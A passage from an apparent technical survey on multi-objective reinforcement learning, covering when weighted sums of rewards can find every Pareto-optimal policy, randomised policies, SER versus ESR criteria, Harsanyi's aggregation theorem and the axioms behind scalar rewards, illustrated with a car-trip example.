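A linear map turns a polytope into another polytope, so the return vectors also form a polytope. Each of its corners comes from a corner of the set of frequencies. Each corner of the set of frequencies is the unique best point for some linear score, and a linear score of the frequencies is the return in an ordinary MDP. An ordinary MDP always has a deterministic, stationary optimal policy, so every corner belongs to such a policy.

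In White's example, an agent repeatedly chooses between rewards of (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1). With γ = 0.9, the discounted frequencies of the three actions must be non-negative and sum to 10, so the return vectors fill a triangle with corners (30, 0), (0, 30) and (10, 10). Alternating between the first two actions gives them frequencies of about 5.26 and 4.74. An agent without memory that takes the first action with probability 0.526 and the second otherwise has the same frequencies and so the same return vector.

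### Why the weights then miss nothing

Weighted sums rely on convexity. Take any Pareto-optimal return vector $\mathbf{V}^*$ in the polytope, and maximise the total $V_1 + \dots + V_d$ over attainable vectors that are at least as high as $\mathbf{V}^*$ on every objective. The only such vector is $\mathbf{V}^*$, since any other would dominate it, so $\mathbf{V}^*$ is the solution.

This is a linear programme, a problem of maximising a linear function under linear constraints. The duality theorem for such programmes says that prices can replace the constraints. For each objective there is a price $\lambda_i \geq 0$ such that $\mathbf{V}^*$ also maximises

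$$(1+\lambda_1)V_1 + \dots + (1+\lambda_d)V_d$$

over the whole attainable set. That is a weighted sum with strictly positive weights. For the fair coin between the city and the highway, prices of 5/3 and 0 work. They give weights in the ratio 8/3 to 1, which are the break-even weights again.

This proof depends on the attainable set having flat sides. If the set were a quarter of a disc, its topmost point would be Pareto-optimal, but only a weight of zero on the horizontal objective would select it. Grand-Clément shows that some non-negative weights select each Pareto-optimal point of a convex set, and that these weights can all be positive if the set is a polytope.

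The result has been known for a long time. Roijers and colleagues derive the whole front from mixtures of deterministic policies and cite a proof by Wakuta (1999) that uses stationary random policies. In *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) credit Lu and colleagues (2022) with showing that weighted sums find every Pareto-optimal policy when the agent may randomise. They also give their own example of weighted sums failing for deterministic policies.

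Authors do not always say which class of policies they mean. The mining example holds only if the owner must send the equipment to one site permanently. If the owner can switch sites from week to week at no cost, some schedule for the two single-mineral sites yields more of both minerals than the mixed site does. Roijers and colleagues discuss random policies in detail later in the same survey, but someone who quotes only the example would draw a stronger conclusion than it supports. In summarising their findings, Qiu and colleagues use "deterministic" both for the class where weighted sums miss policies and for the class where they cover all of them. Their discussion of earlier work makes clear that the second should be "stochastic".

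The proof also requires all objectives to share one transition function. MOMDPs satisfy this by definition, but it can fail when each objective represents a different expert's model of how the world responds to actions. Grand-Clément gives an example with two such models in which the agent must remember its past actions to reach the Pareto front. Maximising even an equally weighted sum of returns under two models is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently.

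### Where the limit survives

When the agent must not choose at random, as may be the case in medicine, options like the bypass remain Pareto-optimal, but weighted sums cannot find them. Grand-Clément rules out random choice for a practical reason, which is that it leaves part of the decision to a random number generator, and this is hard to explain to practitioners.

The amount of randomness needed is often small, though. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (Luo and Pappas, 2026) shows that, for agents that minimise long-run average costs, a policy on an edge of the front needs to randomise in only one state, and a mixture of at most $K$ deterministic policies reaches any point on a front with $K$ objectives. Memory can also replace randomness in tasks that repeat. In White's example with γ = 0.9, a deterministic agent can reach every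 point on the front by taking the first two actions in the right order. This isn't possible for a single car trip, and whether to judge that trip by its average result depends on preferences rather than the shape of the front.

Restricted policy classes can bring the dents back even with random choice. The proof assumes that the agent can set its action probabilities independently in every state, while a neural network of fixed form may be unable to do so. Suppose a robot turns left or right twice in a row. Two left turns earn (1, 0), two right turns earn (0, 1), and one of each earns nothing. A small network cannot tell the two decisions apart, so it turns left with the same probability $x$ both times. Its return vector is $(x^2, (1-x)^2)$, for example (0.25, 0.25) at $x = 0.5$. Every $x$ is Pareto-optimal within this class, but for any weights the score

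$$w\,x^2 + (1-w)(1-x)^2$$

is highest at $x = 0$ or $x = 1$. The weights select only the two extremes. The designer can remedy this by training one network for each extreme and tossing a coin between them before the start, which averages (0.5, 0.5).

"Non-convex" means something different when it describes the optimisation problem rather than the front. Grand-Clément points out that the expected return contains products of the action probabilities in different states, so it is not a concave function of the policy. Training can therefore be difficult even though the attainable set is convex. Ma and colleagues note that the space of feasible policies in constrained reinforcement learning can be "exceedingly nonconvex". This non-convexity does not by itself create unsupported policies. For instance, a cap on expected total cost is a linear constraint on the frequencies, so the set of attainable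 return vectors stays convex.

### Ties, jumps and zero weights

Even when the agent is unrestricted, a Pareto-optimal return vector that is best for some weights may be tied with others. Tossing a fair coin between the city and the highway is best at the weights (8/11, 3/11), but both pure routes and every other mixture of them are equally good there, and no weights make the coin toss the only best choice. In general, the return vectors that are best for given weights form a face of the polytope, which may be a corner, an edge or a larger flat side. Standard solvers usually return a deterministic policy, which in this example is one of the two pure routes.

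A solver that returns one deterministic policy for each set of weights finds the corners of the front but not the edges and faces between them. This explains Luo and Pappas's remark that going through all weights is "neither tractable nor sufficient" for constructing the entire front, although they prove that each corner is best for some positive weights.

Ties also make behaviour change abruptly. The driver switches from the highway to the city at an efficiency weight of 8/11, and no weight produces anything in between. For this reason, Qiu and colleagues call the solutions of weighted sums less controllable, even when the agent may randomise, and recommend Chebyshev scalarisation. In the car trip, the best policy under this method takes the city route with probability 49% at a weight of 0.72 and 50% at 0.73, so a small change in the weights has a small effect.

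The jumps are a problem for designers who adjust the weights to reach a balance they have in mind but have not written down. They don't matter to a driver who really does trade the objectives at a fixed rate, because at the break-even weights that driver is indifferent between all the tied options.

If some weights are zero, a solver may select a dominated policy. Suppose a detour takes exactly as long as the city route but burns more fuel, giving it a value of (−1.8, −2.3). With all the weight on efficiency, the two routes tie, and a solver may return the detour even though the city route dominates it. Grand-Clément shows that a best policy under weights that include zeros may be only weakly Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other policy is better on every objective at once. If all the weights are positive, every best policy is Pareto-optimal, so even a very small weight on fuel rules out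 the detour.

### Computing a policy for every set of weights

When the weights are unknown before training, the designer can compute a convex coverage set. Testing a grid of weights can miss a policy that is best only in a narrow interval between two grid points. Optimistic linear support instead chooses the weights to try one at a time. As Li, Ju and Shroff (2024) describe it in *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?*, the method solves, at each stage, the single-objective problem that could improve the current set of policies the most.

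To see the steps, replace the bypass with a better road, a tunnel at (−1.9, −1.5), and suppose the algorithm does not know about it yet:

1. The algorithm solves the problem with all the weight on efficiency, which gives the city route, and with all the weight on sustainability, which gives the highway.
2. It finds the weight at which these two tie, 8/11. Both score about −1.855 there.
3. It calculates how much better an undiscovered policy could be at this weight. No route is faster than the city or cleaner than the highway, so no score can exceed about −1.636. The possible gain is about 0.22.
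4. It solves the problem at 8/11 and finds the tunnel, which scores about −1.791.
5. The tunnel ties with the highway at a weight of 0.6 and with the city at 5/6. The algorithm solves the problem at both weights, finds nothing better and stops.

The algorithm is called "optimistic" because, when several tie points are open, it checks the one with the largest possible gain first. It can stop once it has checked all the tie points because the best attainable score is a convex function of the weights. Such a function never rises above the straight line between two of its values, so a policy that is optimal at both ends of an interval of weights is optimal throughout. If the designer stops the algorithm early, the policies found so far fall short of optimal by at most the largest possible gain remaining. If the bypass replaced the tunnel, the search at 8/11 would find no improvement, and the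 algorithm would return only the city and the highway.

An agent that may randomise can reach every point on the Pareto front by mixing policies from the convex coverage set, but Roijers and colleagues warn that it should mix only neighbouring policies. Flipping a coin to choose between the city and the highway scores (−1.95, −1.6) on average, which the tunnel dominates. With randomisation, the front consists of mixtures of the city and the tunnel and mixtures of the tunnel and the highway. With two objectives, sorting the policies by travel time shows which ones are neighbours. With three or more, finding the faces of the front from a list of its corners takes considerable further work, as Li and colleagues point out.

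Li and colleagues avoid this work by moving along the front. They prove that neighbouring corners almost always belong to deterministic policies that differ in a single state. Exceptions require exact coincidences among the rewards and transition probabilities, and the proof assumes that the agent may start in any state. Their algorithm finds a first corner by solving one ordinary MDP with arbitrary positive weights. It then evaluates every policy that differs from that corner's policy in one state, discards the dominated ones and computes the faces that meet at the corner. A face belongs to the front if some set of positive weights makes all its points optimal. The algorithm keeps those faces, adds their other corners to a queue and repeats the procedure at each queued corner until none remain.

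In one illustration with five states, five actions and three objectives, each policy has only 20 alternatives that differ from it in a single state, out of 3,125 deterministic policies. The algorithm takes one round per corner of the front, so a front with very many corners still takes a long time to compute.

Luo and Pappas extend this geometry from discounted totals to long-run average costs, and they give a formula for the randomness on each edge. Suppose two neighbouring policies differ in one state, which they visit in shares $\nu_1$ and $\nu_2$ of all steps. To reach the point that gives the first policy's cost vector a share $b$, the agent follows the first policy in that state with probability

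$$\alpha = \frac{b\,\nu_1}{b\,\nu_1 + (1-b)\,\nu_2}.$$

If the first policy visits the state in 20% of steps and the second in 60%, reaching the midpoint requires α = 0.25, not 0.5. Luo and Pappas apply their results to the problem of when a sensor should spend energy on sending its estimates. The corners there are threshold policies, so Luo and Pappas obtain the exact front without solving any MDP. Both algorithms need a complete model of the problem, which restricts them to fairly small planning tasks.

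### Choosing weights that spread the policies out

In larger problems, designers usually train policies for a limited number of weights and hope that the results cover the front. *SURF* (Jiang, Huang and Chen, 2026) explains why evenly spaced weights rarely give evenly spaced policies. It considers agents that are penalized for departing from a reference policy, in proportion to the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. With this penalty, each set of weights has a single best policy, which changes smoothly with the weights.

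The car trip shows the problem. Suppose the reference policy is a fair coin between the city and the highway, and the penalty is 0.1 times the divergence. The best policy then takes the city with probability $1/(1 + e^{-(11w - 8)})$, where $w$ is the weight on efficiency. Five evenly spaced weights give these results:

| Weight on efficiency | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
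| Probability of the city route | 0.03% | 0.5% | 8% | 56% | 95% |

Three of the five policies almost always take the highway, and none takes it with a probability between 8% and 56%. The weights 0, 0.62, 0.72, 0.81 and 1 would give probabilities of about 0%, 24%, 48%, 71% and 95%.

Jiang and colleagues find such weights by measuring how fast the return vector moves along the front as the weight changes. With two objectives, this speed is the length of the derivative, and adding it up gives the fraction of the front that the agent has covered by weight $w$:

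$$\Phi(w) = \frac{\int_0^w \left\| \mathbf{V}'(u) \right\| du}{\int_0^1 \left\| \mathbf{V}'(u) \right\| du}$$

To get $N + 1$ evenly spaced policies, the designer chooses the weights at which Φ equals 0, $1/N$, $2/N$, …, 1. (Jiang and colleagues include the penalty in the objectives when they measure distance, while the example above uses only time and fuel.) Φ is usually unknown, so SURF estimates it by training policies at some initial weights and measuring the distances between neighbouring results. It then updates its estimate and moves the weights to match. In tests from simple one-step choices to language models, SURF covered the front more evenly than other methods with the same training budget.

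The method relies on the smoothness that the penalty creates. Without the penalty, the return vector in a finite MDP stays at one corner over an interval of weights and then jumps to the next, so no choice of weights can spread the policies more evenly than the corners allow. But the penalty also gives some probability to every action the reference policy might take. If the reference policy sometimes took the back road, the agent would too, even though the highway is both faster and cleaner.

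## Theory: which preferences a weighted sum can express

A driver who cares only about averages doesn't need the bypass, because she can toss a fair coin to choose between the city and the highway. But if she wants every trip to be reasonably fast and reasonably clean, the coin doesn't help, because each toss sends her to one extreme or the other.

### Averages or single trips

Let $\mathbf{G}$ be the vector of total rewards from one run of a policy, and let $u$ be a utility function. Under scalarised expected returns (SER), the agent averages the outcomes on each objective first and then applies $u$ to the averages. Under expected scalarised returns (ESR), it applies $u$ to each single outcome first and then averages the scores:

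$$\text{SER: } u\left(\mathbb{E}[\mathbf{G}]\right) \qquad\qquad \text{ESR: } \mathbb{E}\left[u(\mathbf{G})\right]$$

The two criteria can disagree about the coin. Suppose the driver judges by the largest shortfall from the best attainable levels, with each shortfall divided by the range of its objective, so that lower figures are better:

| Policy | Average first (SER) | Score each trip first (ESR) |
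|---|---|---|
| City | 1 | 1 |
| Highway | 1 | 1 |
| Bypass | 0.625 | 0.625 |
| Fair coin between city and highway | 0.5 | 1 |

The coin's average result, (−1.95, −1.6), falls short by half the range on both objectives, so the coin ranks above the bypass under SER. But each individual trip goes through the city or along the highway and has a shortfall of 1, so the bypass ranks higher under ESR.

The right criterion depends on how the user experiences the results. Hayes and colleagues recommend SER for a commuter whose employer tolerates occasional late arrivals, because early days make up for late ones, and ESR for a commuter who pays a fine each time she is late.

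A weighted sum is linear, so it gives the same score under both criteria: $\mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbb{E}[\mathbf{G}] = \mathbb{E}[\mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{G}]$. No weights can distinguish a coin toss from a route that reliably delivers the coin toss's averages. Those averages dominate the bypass, so every weighted sum ranks the coin toss at least as high as the bypass. No weights can therefore express the preference of a driver who wants balance on every trip and so ranks the bypass higher.

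Allowing random choice overcomes the limits of weighted sums under SER, but not under ESR. The ESR score of a random policy is an average of the scores of the options it might choose, so it can't exceed the best of them. The bypass is therefore still the best option for this driver even if she may randomise.

Memory matters under ESR. Suppose traffic makes the first half of a trip either fast with high fuel use or slow with low fuel use. A driver who wants a balanced total has to remember how the first half went so that she can compensate in the second. One solution is to include the running totals in the state and give the agent a reward of $u(\mathbf{G})$ at the end of the trip. This produces an ordinary MDP with a single reward, but that reward is not a weighted sum of the original ones, and the state space may be much larger.

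Without the extra memory, redesigning the reward usually fails, as Skalse and Abate (2024) prove for a single objective in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*. Someone may prefer a certain return of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble has the higher average, 5.5. Economists model this caution with a concave utility function, under which each extra unit adds less than the one before. Skalse and Abate show that no reward function can build such caution into the return. If the discount factor is at least 0.5 and two reward functions rank all conceivable trajectories in the same order, then one return is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant. A custom reward can work in the exceptional case of a tree-shaped environment, where each state reveals how the agent got there, but the designer needs detailed knowledge of the environment, and the reward would produce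 different behaviour elsewhere.

### Harsanyi's theorem

The economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that, under certain conditions, a group's preferences must be a weighted sum of its members' preferences. The theorem concerns lotteries, which are options with uncertain outcomes, and it has three conditions:

1. Expected utility for individuals: each member ranks lotteries by the average of some utility function $U_i$.
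2. Expected utility for the group: the group ranks lotteries by the average of a utility function $U_G$.
3. Pareto indifference: if every member is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the group.

It follows that there are weights $w_i$ and a constant $c$ such that

$$U_G = c + w_1 U_1 + \dots + w_k U_k.$$

The reasoning is short. By Pareto indifference, the group's score for a lottery depends only on the list of the members' expected utilities, so it is some function $F$ of that list. Now toss a coin between two lotteries with lists $\mathbf{x}$ and $\mathbf{y}$. The members' expected utilities are the averages of the two lists, and the group's score must be the average of its two scores:

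$$F\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\mathbf{x} + \tfrac{1}{2}\mathbf{y}\right) = \tfrac{1}{2}F(\mathbf{x}) + \tfrac{1}{2}F(\mathbf{y})$$

The same holds for biased coins. A function that respects all such averages is a weighted sum plus a constant.

The theorem allows negative weights. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, allows them deliberately, because if everyone is indifferent except a sociopath, the group may reasonably want the opposite of what the sociopath wants. Ensuring that all weights are positive requires a stronger condition, under which the group prefers an option whenever some members prefer it and nobody objects.

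The theorem also applies to a single agent, with the agent's values in place of the group's members and the total reward on each value in place of each member's utility. Suppose the agent's preferences follow expected utility theory, and it is indifferent between any two options that have the same expected total reward on every value. It must then rank options by a weighted sum of those expected totals.

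### The analogue for reinforcement learning

Skalse and Abate extend this result to MOMDPs. They define a task as a ranking of all policies, including random ones, that depends only on the expected return on each objective. They consider single rewards that are Markov, meaning that they depend only on the current state and action, and they keep the states, actions, transitions and discount factor fixed. They prove that if any such reward produces the ranking, some weighted sum of the original rewards does too. Designers therefore can't express any more of these tasks by using a Markov reward that isn't a weighted sum.

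This does not follow directly from Harsanyi's theorem, which assumes finitely many outcomes and considers every lottery over them. An MDP can have infinitely many trajectories, and the agent can choose only the lotteries that some policy produces.

The proof again relies on the fact that every return, including the single reward's, is a linear function of the state-action frequencies. The ranking depends only on the returns on the objectives, so a small change in the frequencies that leaves those returns the same must also leave the single reward's return the same. A linear function that stays constant under every such change must be a weighted sum of the objectives' returns, up to a constant. The proof needs only one policy from which the frequencies can shift slightly in any direction the transitions permit, and a policy that gives every action positive probability is enough. Skalse and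 Abate assume that every policy has this property, but deterministic policies lack it because they give some actions zero probability.

Skalse and Abate derive several impossibility results from the theorem. The car trip illustrates most of them, because any single reward gives a fair coin exactly the average of the scores of the city and the highway:

| Preference | Ranking in the car trip | When a single reward works anyway |
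|---|---|---|
| Maximin: make the worst objective as good as possible (each scaled from 0 to 1) | The coin beats both routes, which tie | One objective is the lowest for every policy |
| Targets: meet as many as possible (−2.0 for efficiency, −1.7 for sustainability) | The coin meets both, each route only one | All policies meet the same targets |
| Constraint: be as fast as possible with sustainability of at least −1.7 | Coin, then highway, then city | All policies or none meet the minimum, or both rewards rank policies alike |

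In each row the coin comes first, although a single reward would have to put it between the two routes or level with both.

A weighted sum can also fail to represent a lexicographic order, for a subtler reason. If the city and the highway are the only routes, a driver who puts efficiency first is easy to represent, because the two objectives rank all policies in opposite orders and efficiency alone gives the whole ranking. This no longer works once the bypass is added. The fair coin and the bypass tie on efficiency, and the driver prefers the coin because it saves fuel, so sustainability needs some positive weight. Suppose efficiency gets 1,000 times as much weight. A coin that selects the city with probability 49.99% averages about (−1.95003, −1.6). The driver prefers the bypass because it is very slightly faster, but the weighted sum scores the coin 0.07 higher. With a larger ratio, the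 same problem arises for coins even closer to fair.

Skalse and Abate offer the intuition that a maximin agent may need to remember which rewards it has collected. That is true under ESR, but their theorem concerns expected returns. If an agent repeatedly chooses between one unit of reward on one objective and one unit on the other, it can maximize the smaller of the two expected returns without any memory by tossing a fair coin each time. The obstacle under SER is that no single reward function can make the coin toss strictly better than both of the options it chooses between.

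### Testing the conditions

The SER driver and the ESR driver violate different conditions of Harsanyi's theorem. The SER driver cares only about averages, so she satisfies Pareto indifference, but she violates expected utility by ranking the coin toss above both the city and the highway. The ESR driver maximises the expected value of $u$, so she satisfies expected utility, but she violates Pareto indifference by preferring a route that always scores (−1.95, −1.6) to a coin toss with the same averages.

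Whether the SER driver is unreasonable depends on whether she faces the choice repeatedly or only once. A commuter who drives every day receives the mixture, so a month of alternating routes isn't much of a gamble. If an outcome is a month of driving rather than a single trip, her wish for a balanced total is compatible with expected utility, although the reward would have to depend on the month's running totals. A patient who receives a treatment once never experiences the average, so it is harder to see why a coin toss between two bad extremes should be better for them than either extreme.

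The ESR driver's violation looks sensible, and redefining her values can sometimes remove it. If she dislikes long delays more than in proportion to their length, the designer can score each trip's delay on a curved scale and then weight the new scores. But this works only if she judges each value separately. For example, one fair coin flip might decide between the city and the highway, and another between an ideal route, as fast as the city and as clean as the highway, and a terrible one, as slow as the highway and as dirty as the city. Both flips give an even chance of the best and the worst level on each value, so any sum of separate scores rates them equally. A driver who judges each trip by its largest shortfall prefers the flip with the ideal route, because its average largest shortfall is 0.5 and the other's is 1. Rescaling individual values can't represent this preference, because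 it depends on how the values combine within a trip.

Harsanyi's theorem also requires everyone to use the same probabilities. Pitis, citing Desai and colleagues, notes that it fails if people's preferences come from different beliefs. For example, residents around a reservoir may disagree about how likely a flood is as well as how much it matters. An MOMDP avoids the problem by giving all objectives the same transition function, but someone has to decide whose estimate of the flood risk to use.

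It is also debatable whether a reward must rank all policies or only identify the best one. Skalse and Abate point out that for any deterministic, stationary policy, some Markov reward makes that policy optimal. For instance, the designer can give a reward of 0 for each action the policy would take and −1 for any other. Similarly, a bonus for taking the bypass makes it the best route, though no weighted sum of time and fuel does. But the designer must already know which policy is best, and the reward is no longer derived from the values. Skalse and Abate defend the stricter requirement because training rarely finds the best policy in complex environments, so the reward must also rank the imperfect ones correctly.

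### The axioms behind a single reward

The theorem concerns agents that already have several rewards. A more basic question is when anyone's goals can be reduced to a single reward at all. Sutton's reward hypothesis implies that they always can. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, identify the exact conditions under which it holds. They represent goals as preferences over lotteries of histories, which are sequences of observations and actions, and start with the four axioms that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern used for expected utility:

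1. Completeness: for any two lotteries, the person prefers one or is indifferent.
2. Transitivity: preferences do not go round in circles.
3. Independence: if A is better than B, then a coin toss between A and C is better than the same toss between B and C.
4. Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, then some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

These axioms hold if and only if there is a utility function whose average ranks all lotteries correctly. They already guarantee a reward of sorts: after each step, the agent can receive the amount by which the step changed the utility of its history. But this reward may depend on everything that has happened so far. For a Markov reward, Bowling and colleagues add a fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference. Let $t$ be a single step, and let $t \cdot A$ mean that $t$ happens before A. For any A and B, the person must be indifferent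 between these two lotteries:

$$\frac{1}{1+\gamma}(t \cdot A) + \frac{\gamma}{1+\gamma}B \;\sim\; \frac{1}{1+\gamma}(t \cdot B) + \frac{\gamma}{1+\gamma}A$$

This means that putting the same step before A and B multiplies the strength of the preference between them by γ. With γ = 1, a person facing an even chance of A or B does not mind which one the extra step delays. The factor can differ from step to step, so the axiom covers discounted rewards as well as tasks with a definite end. The Markov Reward Theorem says that all five axioms hold exactly when some reward $r$ gives the right utilities by the rule

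$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h),$$

where $h$ is the rest of the history.

In effect, people who doubt that one reward is enough for several values reject one of these axioms. A driver who sets a minimum for average sustainability rejects independence. If the minimum is −1.7, she prefers the highway to the city because the city falls below it. When each option is mixed half and half with the highway, the highway stays the same and the city becomes the fair coin. The fair coin meets the minimum and is faster than the highway, so her preference reverses. Bowling and colleagues give a similar example for constrained MDPs, in which an agent maximises one reward subject to limits on others, and show that constrained MDPs can also violate continuity.

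Someone who finds justice and mercy impossible to compare has reason to question the completeness axiom. Being unable to compare two options is different from being indifferent between them, because a small improvement to one option would settle the choice for someone who is indifferent but may not for someone who can't compare them. Bowling and colleagues mention versions of the theory without completeness, but Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues define a value system so that it must rank every pair of options.

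Psychologists have found many cases where people's choices violate the axioms. Bowling and colleagues reply that a goal can be rational even if people pursue it irrationally. Their reply defends the hypothesis as a claim about goals, but it doesn't help a designer who has to infer those goals from people's choices.

Strict priorities violate continuity. Melvin Hausner showed in 1954 that a person who satisfies the other three axioms ranks lotteries by a list of expected utilities in lexicographic order. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) extends this to step-by-step decisions by adding an axiom called memorylessness, under which an event either leaves the ranking of everything that follows unchanged or ends the task.

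| Result | Change to the four axioms | What represents the preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann and Morgenstern | None | The average of one utility, which may depend on the whole history |
| Bowling and colleagues | Adds temporal γ-indifference | One Markov reward |
| Hausner | Drops continuity | Several utilities in lexicographic order |
| Shakerinava and colleagues | Drops continuity, adds memorylessness | Several Markov rewards in lexicographic order |

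Hausner's theorem does not specify how many utilities the list needs. Shakerinava and colleagues describe a case that needs exactly two, based on an axiom they call Safety First. Under this axiom, any chance of one catastrophic outcome makes a lottery worse than every safe lottery. The agent first maximises the probability of avoiding the catastrophe and uses ordinary reward only to break ties. In their example, an agent on a small map avoids the side with higher rewards when that side is more dangerous, and heads towards it when both sides are equally safe.

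Giving up continuity causes few mathematical difficulties. As long as the discount factors are below 1, a finite lexicographic MDP always has a deterministic, stationary policy that is best from every starting state. A constrained MDP may lack one, since its best policy may have to randomise and may depend on where the agent starts. Shakerinava and colleagues attribute the difference to independence, which, of the two, only constrained MDPs violate.

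Strict priorities may cause bigger problems in practice. Two real actions rarely carry exactly the same risk, so a driver with a strict priority for avoiding fatal accidents would hardly ever consider comfort, time or fuel, and would take any detour that lowered the risk by one in a billion. Most people accept tiny risks to save time, as continuity implies. Shakerinava and colleagues concede that objectives that cannot be traded off may be uncommon in practice.

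### When a large weight is enough

Defenders of a single reward can reply that a strict priority needs only a very large weight. In any one finite MDP, they are right about the best policy. Suppose the lexicographic optimum has returns $(V_1^*, V_2^*)$, with the higher-ranked value first. A policy that does worse on the higher-ranked value can win the weighted sum only by doing better on the other one. To prevent this, the ratio of the weights must exceed

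$$\frac{V_2 - V_2^*}{V_1^* - V_1}$$

for each such policy. There are finitely many deterministic, stationary policies, so one of these ratios is the largest, and any ratio above it is enough. Random policies make no difference, because the best score under any weights always belongs to some deterministic policy.

For a driver who puts efficiency first and has only the city and the highway, this is the break-even ratio of 8/3. Now suppose a new road opens that scores (−1.81, −1.0). It is only 0.01 slower than the city but saves one unit of fuel, so the ratio must exceed 1/0.01 = 100 for the agent to keep choosing the city. With a ratio of 10, well above the old minimum, the agent would take the new road. The driver's priorities have not changed, but the weights no longer express them. No finite ratio works for every possible map, because the next road might be only 0.001 slower.

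If one unit of time is ten minutes, the new road takes six seconds longer and uses half the fuel. A driver who takes it does not give time strict priority, so a finite weight describes that driver's preferences better than a lexicographic order does. The argument for strict priority is stronger when the higher-ranked value is a person's life. Even then, a designer with a full model of a fixed environment can calculate a weight large enough to preserve that priority, as one algorithm for moral priorities does. Shakerinava and colleagues accept that simpler scalar rewards may be enough when the environment is known and fixed, but they aim to specify a goal without knowing where the agent will pursue it.

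A very large weight also magnifies estimation errors. At a ratio of 100, an error of 0.01 in estimated efficiency counts as much as a full unit of fuel. An agent still learning how fast the roads are could choose almost arbitrarily between clean and dirty ones.

Skalse and Abate find the same dependence on the environment in what they call modal tasks, which concern what an agent could do as well as what it does. Their example is the instruction that an agent should always be able to return to its starting state. In a given environment, a designer can list the states from which the agent cannot return and penalise it for entering them. But unless a modal task can be restated without referring to what the agent could do, no single reward expresses it in every environment, because the agent may be able to return from a state in one environment but not in another.

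### Values with different time horizons

The theorems so far assume one discount factor for all objectives. People may discount some values more steeply than others, since the pleasure of a comfortable trip is immediate while its effect on the climate lasts for decades. Pitis shows that fixed weights lead to inconsistent behaviour when the discount factors differ.

In his example, an agent chooses between work and play at every step. Playing earns 0.5 with a discount factor of 0.5, and working earns 0.3 with a discount factor of 0.9. The agent adds the two returns with equal weights:

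| Plan | Total |
|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 |
| Always work | 3.00 |
| Play once, then always work | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then always work | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and work from tomorrow on. But tomorrow the agent faces the same choice with the same weights, so it plays and puts off work again. It ends up playing forever, which is the worst plan in the table.

Pitis proves that this is a general problem. He adds dynamic consistency to Harsanyi's conditions, which means that today's ranking of tomorrow's options must match tomorrow's ranking. He also requires the method of combining objectives to work for any combination of preferences and to give every objective some influence. No Markov reward can meet all these conditions when the discount factors differ.

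The main step compares two ways of writing the overall return after an action. By Harsanyi's theorem, the overall return is a weighted sum of the individual returns, so the future return on objective $i$ enters with the coefficient $w_i \gamma_i$. A single reward with discount factor γ would give it the coefficient $w_i \gamma$. These can match for every objective only if

$$\gamma = \gamma_1 = \gamma_2 = \dots$$

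To remain consistent, the agent has to multiply each objective's weight by that objective's discount factor at every step. After one step, the weights are 0.9 for work and 0.5 for play. Working then counts for 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27 and playing for 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so the agent sticks to its plan. After five steps, the weights are about 0.59 and 0.03, a ratio of about 19 to 1. The reward for the same action in the same situation therefore has to depend on when the action happens, which no fixed Markov reward allows. Adding only one number per objective to the state, to track the current weights, solves this problem.

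This remedy makes the agent consistent by binding it permanently to its initial priorities, and the values with short horizons gradually lose all their influence. Pitis himself argues against binding an agent this way over long periods, because later generations should not have to carry out their ancestors' preferences. As a compromise, he proposes historical discounting, in which the weights drift as described but the agent also pulls them part of the way back to their current starting values at each step. In one example, the agent gradually comes to value occasional play. With a moderately strong pull, it plays once, works for 14 steps and then plays every tenth step. This plan is worth 3.105 by the agent's original preferences, compared with 3.2 for the plan that binds it permanently.

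When the discount factors are equal, the conflict disappears. Pitis sees his results as justifying weighted sums in that case, if one accepts the axioms.

### The dispute over whether reward is enough

Silver and colleagues argued in *Reward is enough* (2021) that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving to maximise reward. Vamplew and colleagues replied in *Scalar reward is not enough* (2022). The argument conflates the claim that a suitable scalar reward exists with the claim that it is useful to work with one.

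Whether a suitable reward exists depends on what it must do. Skalse and Abate note that one always exists if it only has to make a given deterministic, stationary policy optimal in one known environment. If the reward may depend on the agent's whole history, the four axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern are enough to guarantee one. The existence claim fails when a Markov reward has to rank all policies as a maximin or lexicographic preference does. Silver and his co-authors can accept this result without giving up their thesis, which is about where intelligence comes from, not whether a reward can reproduce every ranking a person might have.

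Vamplew and colleagues mostly address the usefulness of scalar and vector rewards. According to Skalse and Abate, they ask which is a better foundation for general intelligence, with feasibility and safety in mind, and support their view with qualitative arguments and biological evidence. Shakerinava and colleagues cite them for the argument that a scalar reward can encourage unsafe behaviour in safety-critical settings. Such concerns remain even when a suitable reward is proven to exist, since a designer may be unable to find it without first solving the problem.

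Hayes, Vamplew and colleagues add that many people may find it unacceptable to combine ethical and economic considerations in a single number. This objection applies even if the user's preferences are linear, as do their criticisms that the weights are tuned blindly and that a single number hides the reasons for a decision.

Vector rewards are one of several ways to specify a goal. In *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023) compare 17 such methods by the rankings of policies that each can produce. They treat functions of average returns and averages of functions of returns, which correspond to SER and ESR respectively, as separate methods. They conclude that none of the 17 is both more expressive than the others and straightforward to optimise with current techniques. The most expressive methods include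 arbitrary rankings of policies, which can represent any preference but give a learning algorithm very little to learn from.

A designer can train an agent directly on many non-linear preferences. Skalse and Abate suggest that if the utility is a smooth function of the expected returns, an algorithm can calculate how small changes to the policy affect the utility and adjust the policy to increase it. They leave open how much utility the agent loses, in the worst case, if the designer approximates the preference with an ordinary scalar reward instead.

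## Experiments on small problems: weighted sums against the alternatives

The shape of the Pareto front determines which policies a scoring rule would select if the agent knew every return exactly. An agent that learns by trial and error has only estimates, so it may fail to find policies in a concave region of the front even when its scoring rule could select them. Researchers test this on problems small enough that they can compute the whole front in advance.

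### Deep Sea Treasure

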